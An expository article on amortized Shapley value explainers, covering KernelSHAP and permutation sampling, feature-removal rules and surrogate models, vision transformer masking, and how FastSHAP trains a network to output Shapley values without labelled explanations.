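# Neural networks that predict Shapley values in one forward pass

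## What is a Shapley value, and why train a network to predict it?

An amortized explainer is a neural network that explains the predictions of another model. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "church". The explainer takes in the same photograph and outputs a number for how much each region raised or lowered the classifier's confidence in "church". These numbers are estimates of Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The usual methods of estimating Shapley values for a neural network run the classifier hundreds or many thousands of times per photograph. An amortized explainer runs only once per photograph, though training it can take a long time.

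People want such scores because most modern predictors are opaque. You can read a feature's influence off its coefficient in a linear model, but not in a deep network or a large ensemble of decision trees. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert et al., 2022) also points to legal pressure, such as the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection law and the notices that US credit law requires when a lender turns someone down. Shapley values became popular for this purpose after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a framework that connects several earlier explanation methods to Shapley's rule.

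### From a model to a game

Shapley's rule starts from a function that assigns a number to every group of players. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Using Shapley's rule to divide the profit from a day when everyone turns up requires knowing what every smaller group of employees would have earned.

A classifier takes all its inputs at once, so computing Shapley values for it requires a rule for what it outputs when only the features in some subset $S$ are known. This rule is called the value function, $v(S)$. It can fill in the missing features with average values, for instance, or use a surrogate model, which is a copy of the classifier retrained to predict from inputs with some features masked. The choice of $v$ affects the Shapley values and raises its own difficulties, but the arithmetic below works with any $v$.

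Here is a small made-up case. A spam filter looks at three words in a message, and its score depends on which of them it can see:

| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Words 1 and 2 are mildly suspicious apart and very suspicious together. Word 3 does nothing. How much of the final 0.7 belongs to word 1? If the filter sees it first, it adds 0.2. If the filter has already seen word 2, it adds 0.6. Shapley's answer is to average over every order in which the features could appear:

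| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0** |

So the Shapley values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Together, the two words contribute 0.7, which is 0.4 more than the sum of their separate contributions, 0.2 and 0.1. Each word's Shapley value is its separate contribution plus half of that extra 0.4.

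Many orders repeat the same comparison, so one can collect them. Write $D$ for the set of all $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the subset $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the spam game, feature 1 adds 0.2 to the empty subset (weight 1/3), 0.6 to {2} (weight 1/6), 0.2 to {3} (weight 1/6) and 0.6 to {2, 3} (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is again 0.4.

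Two properties of Shapley values matter most for what follows. The first is efficiency, meaning that the values add up to the full prediction minus the prediction with no features, $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$. This holds in the table because each row tracks the score from 0 to 0.7, so its entries must sum to 0.7. The second is that a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets exactly zero, as word 3 does. Features with identical contributions also get identical credit. Lundberg and Lee showed that if an explanation has to be a sum of per-feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before.

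These guarantees apply to $v$ and only indirectly to the model. Chen and colleagues stress this because, under some value functions, a feature the model never uses can change $v$ and get credit if it is correlated with a feature the model does use. Every property above still holds in that case.

### What an exact answer costs

Computing all the Shapley values for one prediction requires the value of $v$ at all $2^d$ subsets of the features. With three features, that is 8 values. A census dataset that researchers in this field often use has 12 features and needs 4,096 values, which is manageable. A dataset with 60 features needs about $10^{18}$. A standard vision transformer splits an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and processes them as a sequence. If each patch counts as one feature, there are 196 features and about $10^{59}$ subsets.

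Algebraic shortcuts do not make Shapley values easy to compute in general. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, and according to *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) it is #P-complete (as hard as any problem of counting solutions) even for weighted majority games. In a weighted majority game, each voter's ballot has a fixed weight, and a motion passes when the weights in favour reach a quota. A single artificial neuron with a step-shaped output and on/off inputs computes the same rule, so in the worst case the problem is hard even for one neuron.

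Shapley values are easier to compute for models with special structure. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Exact algorithms exist for decision trees under some value functions. For deep networks, methods such as DeepSHAP use the architecture to approximate Shapley values quickly, but Chen and colleagues list most of these methods as biased, meaning they have a systematic error that running them longer does not remove.

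### Sampling orders and sampling subsets

What remains for a general model is sampling. Shapley himself described a Monte Carlo method in 1960, according to *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution*. The most direct version today is permutation sampling. One draws $k$ orders at random, reveals the features one at a time in each order, records what each feature adds, and averages:

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(v(\rho_j(i)\cup\{i\})-v(\rho_j(i))\Big)$$

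Here $\rho_j(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the $j$-th order. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average no matter how few orders one draws.

A single draw can still be far off. In the spam game, one random order gives (0.2, 0.5, 0) or (0.6, 0.1, 0) with equal probability, while the true values are (0.4, 0.3, 0). Averaging over $k$ orders reduces the standard deviation for word 1 to $0.2/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.02 after a hundred orders and 0.002 after ten thousand, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many orders. Every draw still satisfies efficiency and gives word 3 exactly zero.

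We measure compute in model evaluations, each a run of the model or its surrogate on one masked input. One order of 196 patches takes 195 evaluations, not counting the empty and full images, which all orders share. A hundred orders therefore take about 19,500.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the 2017 paper, takes a less obvious route through linear regression. Suppose one wants to replace $v$ with something much simpler, a function that gives each feature a fixed score $\beta_i$ and predicts $v(S)$ by adding up the scores of the features in $S$. The best such replacement solves a weighted least-squares problem:

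$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d}\ \sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i=v(D)-v(\varnothing)$$

with subset weights

$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With these weights, the best scores are the Shapley values. Charnes and colleagues proved a version of this in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee found an equivalent formulation from econometrics while preparing their own paper. The formula for $\mu$ gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, which is equivalent to requiring the scores to add up exactly.

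The spam game is small enough to check. It has three features, so all six subsets other than the empty and full ones have the same weight, 1/3. With the scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the additive prediction is exact for {3} and {1, 2} and too high by 0.2 for each of the other four subsets, so the squared errors sum to 0.16. No other scores that add up to 0.7 do better; 0.35, 0.35 and 0, for example, give 0.17. The minimum is above zero because two of the words are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and no additive function can reproduce that. For the same reason, a least-squares fit to a real model will normally leave some error even when the scores are the exact Shapley values.

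The constraint matters too, because without it the best fit is 0.32, 0.22 and −0.08. Each score is too low by 0.08, so they add up to 0.46 and the useless word gets a negative score.

Summing over all subsets is infeasible for large $d$, so KernelSHAP draws a random sample of them, in proportion to $\mu(S)$, and solves the regression on the sample. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. The subsets of size $s$ have total weight $(d-1)/(s(d-s))$, so with 196 patches the sampler draws subsets of size 1 about 49 times as often as subsets of size 98, and the same is true of size 195.

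Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the KernelSHAP estimator converges to the true Shapley values as the number of sampled subsets grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased, so they built a variant that provably is and compared the two over 250 runs on one prediction from the census data. Nearly all the error in both came from random variation. They recommended the original because it had negligible bias and clearly lower variance. They also found that drawing each subset together with its complement (paired sampling) speeds up convergence.

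Whether regression or order sampling needs fewer model evaluations for the same accuracy seems to depend on the problem. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more efficient on two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other only 3 of 100. Its regression penalized the scores, which probably helped on the second tree, where most true scores are zero. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found that order sampling generally reached a fixed accuracy with fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP on census, news and bankruptcy data.

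Both are slow on images. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports that KernelSHAP needs more than 100,000 samples to converge for a vision transformer. For an image with 196 features, the standard SHAP software uses 2,440 samples by default, so the resulting estimate is still far from converged.

### Paying the cost once

Both samplers start from scratch on every input. After explaining ten thousand photographs of churches, KernelSHAP needs as many evaluations for the next church as it did for the first. Amortization means doing most of the computation once, during training, so that each later answer takes little computation. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes it generally as replacing a calculation repeated for every data point with a learned function that predicts the result, and notes that variational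 inference and reinforcement learning already rely on the idea. For Shapley values, the learned function is a network $\phi(x;\theta)$ with weights $\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and outputs $d$ numbers, or $d$ numbers for each class.

Explaining an input with a trained explainer network takes far less arithmetic than explaining it with KernelSHAP. In the experiments of Covert, Kim and colleagues, one run of the image classifier takes about 17.6 billion arithmetic operations and one run of the explainer takes about 21.3 billion, because the explainer has a few extra layers. An explanation therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as 1.2 predictions. KernelSHAP at its default setting needs 2,440 predictions, about two thousand times as much arithmetic as the explainer. This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the explainer, so the explainer saves computation overall only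 when it is used on many inputs.

Covert, Kim and colleagues argue that a network can learn to predict Shapley values because similar data points often have similar outputs. A simple bound makes this more precise. Suppose that the value functions for two inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every subset of features. A feature's contribution to a subset is the difference between two values, so it changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ from one input to the other. A Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions, so it also changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. Two photographs that get nearly the same classifier outputs under every masking must therefore have nearly the same explanation, and estimating each explanation by sampling from scratch repeats most of the computation.

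The argument applies only to inputs that the classifier treats alike. Two photographs can look alike to a person while the classifier responds to them differently, and then their explanations need not agree. How smoothly Shapley values vary with the input for a trained classifier has to be measured. It probably helps that the explainer does not have to learn visual features from scratch. Covert, Kim and Lee started theirs from an already trained vision transformer and found this important for training it effectively.

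With permutation sampling or KernelSHAP, anyone who distrusts the estimate for a particular input can spend more evaluations on that input, and the estimate will approach the true value at a known rate. Covert and Lee also show how to calculate the remaining uncertainty along the way. An amortized explainer has neither this convergence guarantee nor an uncertainty estimate, and running it again returns the same numbers. Suppose it outputs 0.45, 0.22 and 0.03 for the spam message. These values correctly add up to 0.7, but all three are wrong, and the output doesn't show by how much. The value for word 3 should be exactly zero, as it would be in every draw of permutation sampling.

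Jethani and colleagues prove that their training objective is at its minimum when the network outputs exact Shapley values, given enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and outputs that satisfy the efficiency property. This guarantee applies to ideal training and to inputs from the training distribution. It does not bound the error on a given photograph after a finite training run. Covert, Kim and Lee concede that their explainer cannot guarantee exact values and add that no approximation algorithm can. That is true for any finite amount of computation, but a user with one important case can get a more accurate answer from a sampler by running it longer, while running a trained network again does not improve its answer.

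### Explainers before FastSHAP

Researchers trained networks to explain other models before they applied the idea to Shapley values. L2X (Jianbo Chen and colleagues, 2018) and INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2018) both train a network to select the most important features of each input. Training needs no precomputed explanations, because one can score a selection directly, for example by how closely the prediction from the selected features matches the original one. Selecting a feature is a yes-or-no decision, which gradient descent can't optimize directly, so methods of this kind use continuous approximations. They output a set of features but do not divide the prediction among them. CXPlain (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) does output a score for each feature. It first generates a training set of explanations, then fits a network to them by supervised learning. The scores are not Shapley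 values, although Jethani and colleagues point out that the same approach could in theory work with any attribution method.

For Shapley values, the difficulty with this approach is the computation needed to label the training set. ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that several of these studies use, has 9,469 training images. Labelling them with converged KernelSHAP estimates, at 100,000 evaluations each, would take nearly a billion runs of the classifier. Covert, Kim and colleagues, who needed near-exact values only to check their results, ran KernelSHAP on just 100 images, with a million samples per image.

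FastSHAP removed the need for that training set in 2021. Shapley values are the solution to KernelSHAP's least-squares problem, so Jethani and colleagues used that problem's squared error as the explainer's training loss. Computing this loss requires only the model's predictions on masked inputs, not Shapley values.

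## How does a model make a prediction with features missing?

FastSHAP's training loss, like every sampling estimator, needs a value function, and defining one requires a removal rule, which is a way to replace the missing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise the results as a score for each feature. Shapley's formula determines only the last of these, so the removal rule still has to be chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of explanation.

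### Three removal rules

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from height and weight, and for one tall patient only the height is available. One could fill in the average weight of all patients. One could run the model many times with the weights of randomly chosen patients and average the outputs. Or one could do the same using only the weights of patients who are equally tall. Write $x_S$ for the known values, $\bar S$ for the missing features, $b$ for a fixed set of default values and $X$ for a random input from the data. The three rules are then

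$$\text{baseline:}\quad v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

$$\text{marginal:}\quad v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The baseline rule runs the model once per subset, but its result depends on the default value chosen. Suppose a feature is equally often +1 and −1, and the model outputs its square. The output is 1 on every real input, so the feature makes no difference. But the feature's mean is 0, so a mean baseline gives $v(\varnothing)=0$ and assigns the feature a Shapley value of 1, the whole output. The marginal rule gives $v(\varnothing)=1$ and a Shapley value of 0.

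The marginal and conditional rules can give different predictions when features are correlated. In an extreme case, the model is $f(x)=x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both features have mean 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained.

| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal $v$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

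Marginal and conditional removal differ only in the value they give feature 2 alone. Under marginal removal, the model gets $x_2=1$ and a random $x_1$. Its output doesn't depend on $x_2$, so it averages 0. Under conditional removal, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the expected output is 1. Whichever feature is added first then contributes the full 1 and the second contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a half.

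The model $2x_1-x_2$ produces exactly the same outputs on this data as the previous model, because the two features are always equal. The conditional credits stay at one half each. The marginal credits become 2 and −1, because marginal removal runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data, and the two formulas differ there. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the general argument. Any constraint that holds on all the data yields a family of models that agree everywhere on the data manifold, the region of input space where real inputs lie, but marginal removal explains each of them differently. Many papers therefore call marginal values "off-manifold" and conditional values "on-manifold". Others call them "interventional" and "observational".

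Conditional removal is hard in practice because it requires knowing how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. With ten yes-or-no features, one can estimate this from the rows of the dataset that match the known values. This doesn't work for photographs, because hardly any two agree exactly on even a few patches.

### Training a surrogate

Frye and colleagues got round this by training a surrogate model to output the conditional expectation directly. FastSHAP uses such a surrogate by default, and so does ViT Shapley, the vision-transformer explainer of Covert, Kim and Lee. The training loop is short:

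1. Take a training input $x$ and run the explained model on all of it. This gives a probability for each class, $f(x)$.
2. Draw a random subset $S$ of the features.
3. Mask everything outside $S$. For tabular data this means overwriting the hidden features with a value that never occurs in the data; Frye and colleagues used −1.
4. Run the surrogate $g$ on the masked input and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_y f_y(x)\log\big(f_y(x)/g_y(x_S)\big)$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.
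5. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the divergence, and repeat with new inputs and subsets.

The surrogate's training loop uses no class labels. The target is always the explained model's output on the full input, even though the surrogate gets only part of that input.

Why should this produce a conditional expectation? Fix a subset $S$ and the visible values $x_S$. Many full inputs share those visible values, and the explained model may give a different output for each. The surrogate receives the same masked input every time, so it has to return a single distribution $q$ for all of them. Write $\bar f=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ for the average of the explained model's outputs. The expected loss is

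$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(X)\,\|\,q)\mid x_S\big]=\sum_y\mathbb{E}\big[f_y(X)\log f_y(X)\mid x_S\big]-\sum_y\bar f_y\log q_y$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y\bar f_y\log\bar f_y$ turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(X)\,\|\,\bar f)\mid x_S\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\bar f\,\|\,q)$$

The first term does not involve $q$, so the surrogate can't change it. The second is never negative and equals zero only when $q=\bar f$, so the best output is the conditional expectation. This argument applies separately to each subset and each set of visible values, so a sufficiently flexible surrogate can reach the best output for all of them at once.

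Suppose two photographs are equally common and look identical in the visible patches, but the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "church". The surrogate's best output is the average of the two, 0.7, but its loss is still about 0.10 because no single number matches both targets. The order of the arguments in the divergence also matters. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f)$ would give a renormalized geometric mean, 0.75 in this example, which is not the desired value function.

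Covert, Kim and Lee point out that a classifier trained with random masking from the start needs no surrogate, because it learns to estimate the probability of each label given whatever is visible. This doesn't help with a classifier already trained without masking.

The proof holds for any distribution over subsets that gives every subset some chance of being drawn. The choice of distribution still matters in a finite training run, because it determines which subsets the surrogate is trained on most often. Jethani and colleagues draw subsets for FastSHAP's surrogate from the KernelSHAP weights, to focus on the subsets used to train the explainer. Covert, Kim and Lee draw the number of visible patches uniformly between 0 and 196 and then pick that many at random. This puts half the draws on images with between a quarter and three quarters of the patches visible, compared with only 19% under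 the KernelSHAP weights. The KernelSHAP weights, as Jethani and colleagues define them, also never select the empty or the full subset, so the proof doesn't cover the surrogate's output in those two cases, though the efficiency constraint depends on both.

A surrogate also saves computation. Marginal removal averages the model's output over many background examples for every subset, so with a hundred examples, each value of $v(S)$ takes a hundred model runs. The surrogate gives the value in one run, which matters when training an explainer requires millions of such values.

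### Hiding patches from a vision transformer

A convolutional network needs a number in every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other values. A transformer can leave the region out instead. It turns each image patch into a vector, called a token, and in each layer it updates every token with a weighted average over all the tokens. A softmax turns scores into these weights, which are positive and add up to one. To hide a patch, Covert, Kim and Lee set its score to a very large negative number before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero and the other weights grow so that the sum stays one. For example, if three patches have scores 2, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and hiding the first patch changes them to 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

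The masking applies in every layer, because if it applied only in the first, a hidden patch's content could still reach the visible patches later. The output for the visible patches is therefore the same as if the hidden tokens had been removed. Masking is more convenient than removing them because images with different numbers of visible patches can go through the network in one batch.

A transformer trained only on whole images may still make poor predictions when most of an image's tokens are missing. Covert, Kim and Lee tested seven ways of handling missing patches on three datasets: ImageNette, the MURA collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, and the Oxford-IIIT Pets photographs, which have 37 classes. They removed random patches from each image and measured the KL divergence of each method's prediction from the classifier's prediction on the whole image. Five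 methods used the original classifier, with attention masking before the softmax, attention masking after it, pixels set to zero, token vectors set to zero, or random patches pasted in from elsewhere in the dataset. The other two used a surrogate, fine-tuned for 50 epochs with either attention masking or zeroed pixels.

With fewer than 25% of the patches missing, most methods' predictions diverged only slightly from the originals, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. Beyond that, the methods without fine-tuning diverged further as more patches were removed. The two fine-tuned versions did about equally well and beat the rest at every level of removal. Classification accuracy showed a similar pattern. So fine-tuning matters much more than the choice between masked attention and blank pixels.

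A Shapley value depends mostly on predictions made with more than 25% of the image missing. When 196 patches are added in random order, the number already visible before a given patch is added is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 195, so more than a quarter of the image is missing in three quarters of the orders. A classifier without fine-tuning would therefore give unreliable predictions for most of the orders being averaged.

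These curves measure divergence from the full-image prediction, which the proof splits into the surrogate's own error and a term for how much information the missing patches carried. The second term is the same for every method at a given number of patches, so the curves rank the methods correctly. They don't show how accurate the surrogate is, because separating the two terms would require the true conditional expectation, which nobody knows for photographs.

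### How accurate are surrogates where one can check?

On small tables, the true conditional expectation can sometimes be computed directly. Frye and colleagues did this by averaging over matching rows in a dataset of ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, with a random forest that predicted whether the person had taken LSD. They trained their surrogate with squared error instead of KL divergence. Both have the same optimum, and squared error also splits into an unavoidable part and the squared distance from the conditional expectation. The unavoidable part was 0.0436. The surrogate's loss was 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for a variational autoencoder (a generative network that fills in plausible values for the missing features) and 0.0634 for marginal removal.

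Subtracting the unavoidable part of the loss leaves about 0.0005 for the surrogate. Its typical error is the square root of that, roughly 0.02 on a probability, against about 0.14 for marginal removal. Ten binary features are an easy case, but the surrogate also had the lowest loss on the abalone, census and handwritten-digit data, where no true optimum was available. On the digits its loss was 0.0121, against 0.0257 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's advantage is that it models the data and not the classifier, so it can be used with any number of classifiers trained on the same data, while a surrogate needs retraining for each one.

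A single surrogate has to cover every subset with one set of weights. Another option is to fit a separate regression for each subset, predicting the explained model's output from only the features in that subset. Earlier comparisons found separate regressions more accurate, but 14 features require 16,384 of them, which rules out methods that are slow to train. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid training a model for each subset by using TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and some new rows as input and predicts the missing column for the new rows in one forward pass, without updating its weights. Computing $v(S)$ for a new subset then only requires giving it different columns.

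Olsen and Christensen first tested TabPFN on simulated data, where the true Shapley values are known. They drew eight features from a multivariate normal distribution, set the correlation between neighbouring features to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and used a smooth model with interactions. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, and at the two highest correlations it also beat the generative ones. Methods that assume normally distributed data did better still, but the normal data favoured them, and they got notably worse when the distribution changed. Averaging eight forward passes, TabPFN's default, took 210 seconds. A single pass took 64 seconds and lost no meaningful accuracy.

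The scores for real data use the same squared-error criterion as Frye and colleagues, so they again include an unavoidable error of unknown size. The table gives these scores (lower is better) and the run times for five datasets. The TabPFN column shows results for separate regressions with eight passes, using a version that its developers also trained on real tables.

| Dataset (features) | Explained model | Marginal removal | Earlier conditional method | TabPFN |
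|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous (7) | Projection pursuit | 8.679 | 1.169, projection pursuit (2 min) | 1.136 (2 min) |
| Abalone, all (8) | Projection pursuit | 9.144 | 1.180, autoencoder (11 h 48 min) | 1.142 (4 min) |
| Diabetes (10) | Partial least squares | 0.196 | 0.126, linear regression (2 s) | 0.125 (14 min) |
| Wine (11) | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071, random forest (9 h 21 min) | 0.129 (29 min) |
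| Adult census (14) | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026, boosted trees | 0.029 (almost 3 days) |

Olsen and Christensen conclude that TabPFN is usually the best method and otherwise only marginally worse, at a fraction of the run time. Their table supports a weaker claim. On the full abalone data, they contrast TabPFN's four minutes with the autoencoder's twelve hours, but projection pursuit regression scored 1.185, almost the same as the autoencoder, in three and a half minutes. On the diabetes data, plain linear regression nearly matched TabPFN in two seconds, no doubt because the explained model was itself linear. On the wine data, TabPFN's score of 0.129 is much closer to that of marginal removal than to the random forest's 0.071, so "marginally worse" seems generous. The census result is more impressive, with three days of computation against 35, and a single pass scored the same 0.029 in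 about eleven hours. They warn that their TabPFN times come from a graphics card and the older times from a single processor core.

TabPFN can also act as a surrogate, with one context for all feature subsets. Marking features as missing only in the new rows worked badly, with scores above 5 on both versions of the abalone data. Olsen and Christensen suspect that the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN rarely had whole columns missing. Adding masked copies of the training rows to the context helped a lot, as did using a separate context for each subset size. The limit of 50,000 context rows restricts both methods. With 14 features, it allows about three rows per subset if the rows are spread over all subsets.

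So far this method is for small tables. All the comparisons evaluate every subset of features, which is impossible for an image with 196 patches. An image explainer still needs a trained surrogate model.

### True to the model or true to the data?

An explainer trained with a surrogate explains the surrogate instead of the original model. Its values add up to the surrogate's prediction and not exactly to the original model's, and any error the surrogate makes on partial inputs carries over into them. A perfect surrogate would remove those errors, but it would still compute conditional expectations, so a feature that the model ignores would still get half the credit if it were a copy of one the model uses. Jethani and colleagues describe this as credit that depends on the information in a feature rather than on its place in the model's formula. People disagree about whether that is a defect.

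Frye and colleagues think Shapley values should be conditional. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in the output when the sex column flips. The new network agreed with the old one on more than 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate. Sex had zero importance in the new network according to marginal Shapley values, while conditional values were similar for both networks. Marginal values therefore look like a way to hide discrimination, since the new network presumably infers sex from other columns.

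Their second argument is that marginal removal runs the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, where its behaviour can be arbitrary. They built outliers from 20 features, of which the first five broke a correlation that held in the rest of the data. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave those five features the five largest values. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal removal had itself created outliers, since the detector flagged many of the spliced inputs even when they contained none of the five odd features.

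Marginal removal gives no credit to a feature the model ignores, even if that feature copies one the model uses. This is the right result if the question is what the model does. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health survey data using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, conditional values gave it credit, although it was not in the model. This also weakens the argument that conditional values help detect discrimination. They would credit sex in any model whose inputs correlate with sex, including one that uses only income, so they don't distinguish a deliberate proxy from an ordinary correlation.

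Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. The first is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule, and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. I would not put much weight on the size of that gap, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is the amount the score falls when that feature is set to its mean, so the test favors the marginal ranking by construction. The marginal rule still suits this purpose, because changing a feature the model ignores can't help an applicant get a loan.

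The second example is a biologist who cares about the genes rather than the model. The experiment simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real expression measurements from leukaemia patients, and fitted a sparse regression. Sparse regression tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the true cause. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. But marginal values worked about as well when the regression spread its weight over correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

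Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all uses because they think conditional values confuse association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. Minorics and Blöbaum later softened their position. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), they and Taufiq accept that marginal values depend on model behaviour that may be irrelevant in practice, but they also find conditional values so dependent on the data distribution that they are misleading. They propose evaluating the model only on the data manifold, and they report that the resulting values barely change when the model changes elsewhere.

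Choosing the removal rule according to the explanation's purpose seems right to me for tables, where marginal removal takes little compute and one can report both kinds of value. A large gap between them shows that correlated features are affecting the explanation. For images I lean towards the surrogate, mainly because the untuned classifiers in the patch-removal experiment became very unreliable once much of the image was gone. The drawback is that a patch may be highlighted only because it predicts what the classifier would find elsewhere in the image. Amortization allows either choice, since FastSHAP's loss accepts any value function, and Jethani and colleagues trained explainers under all three removal rules.

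## How can a network learn Shapley values it has never been shown?

KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for every input. FastSHAP combines these regressions into a single training problem, and the network that solves it outputs Shapley values even though its training data contain none.

### One loss for all inputs

For one input $x$ and one class $y$, KernelSHAP looks for $d$ scores whose sums over subsets come close to the value function. The scores are the unknowns. Jethani and colleagues made the scores the output of a network, $\hat\phi(x,y;\theta)$, so the unknowns became the network's weights $\theta$, which all inputs share. They then averaged KernelSHAP's squared error over inputs, classes and subsets:

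$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y}\,\mathbb E_{S\sim p}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $v_{x,y}(S)$ is the surrogate's probability for class $y$ given only the features of $x$ in $S$. The distribution $p$ is KernelSHAP's weight $\mu(S)$, rescaled to sum to one. In the three-word spam game, each of the six subsets has probability 1/6.

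If the network is flexible enough, minimizing the average error over inputs also minimizes the error on each input. For a single input, this is the problem KernelSHAP solves, so the best scores are the Shapley values, provided that they are forced to add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$.

Jethani and colleagues use the universal approximation theorem to argue that the network is flexible enough to learn Shapley values. Under this theorem, a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The Shapley values vary continuously with the input whenever the value function does, and using a surrogate network makes the value function continuous. This matters for their census and bankruptcy experiments, which explained boosted decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds.

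### One training step

The training loop repeats five steps:

1. Draw a training input $x$, a class $y$ and a subset $S$.
2. Run the explainer on the whole of $x$ to get $d$ scores. Only the surrogate ever gets masked inputs.
3. Normalize, which means adding the same amount to every score so that they sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$.
4. Run the surrogate on $x$ with everything outside $S$ masked, and compute the squared difference between $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ and the sum of the scores in $S$.
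5. Change the explainer's weights slightly in the direction that reduces this squared difference. The surrogate's weights stay as they are.

Suppose the explainer outputs 0.35, 0.35 and 0 for the spam message, whose Shapley values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The scores already add up to 0.7, so normalization doesn't change them. If the subset drawn is {1}, the surrogate's value is 0.2 and the explainer's score is 0.35, so the squared error is 0.0225. The update lowers the score of word 1. Normalization keeps the total at 0.7, so the other two scores rise.

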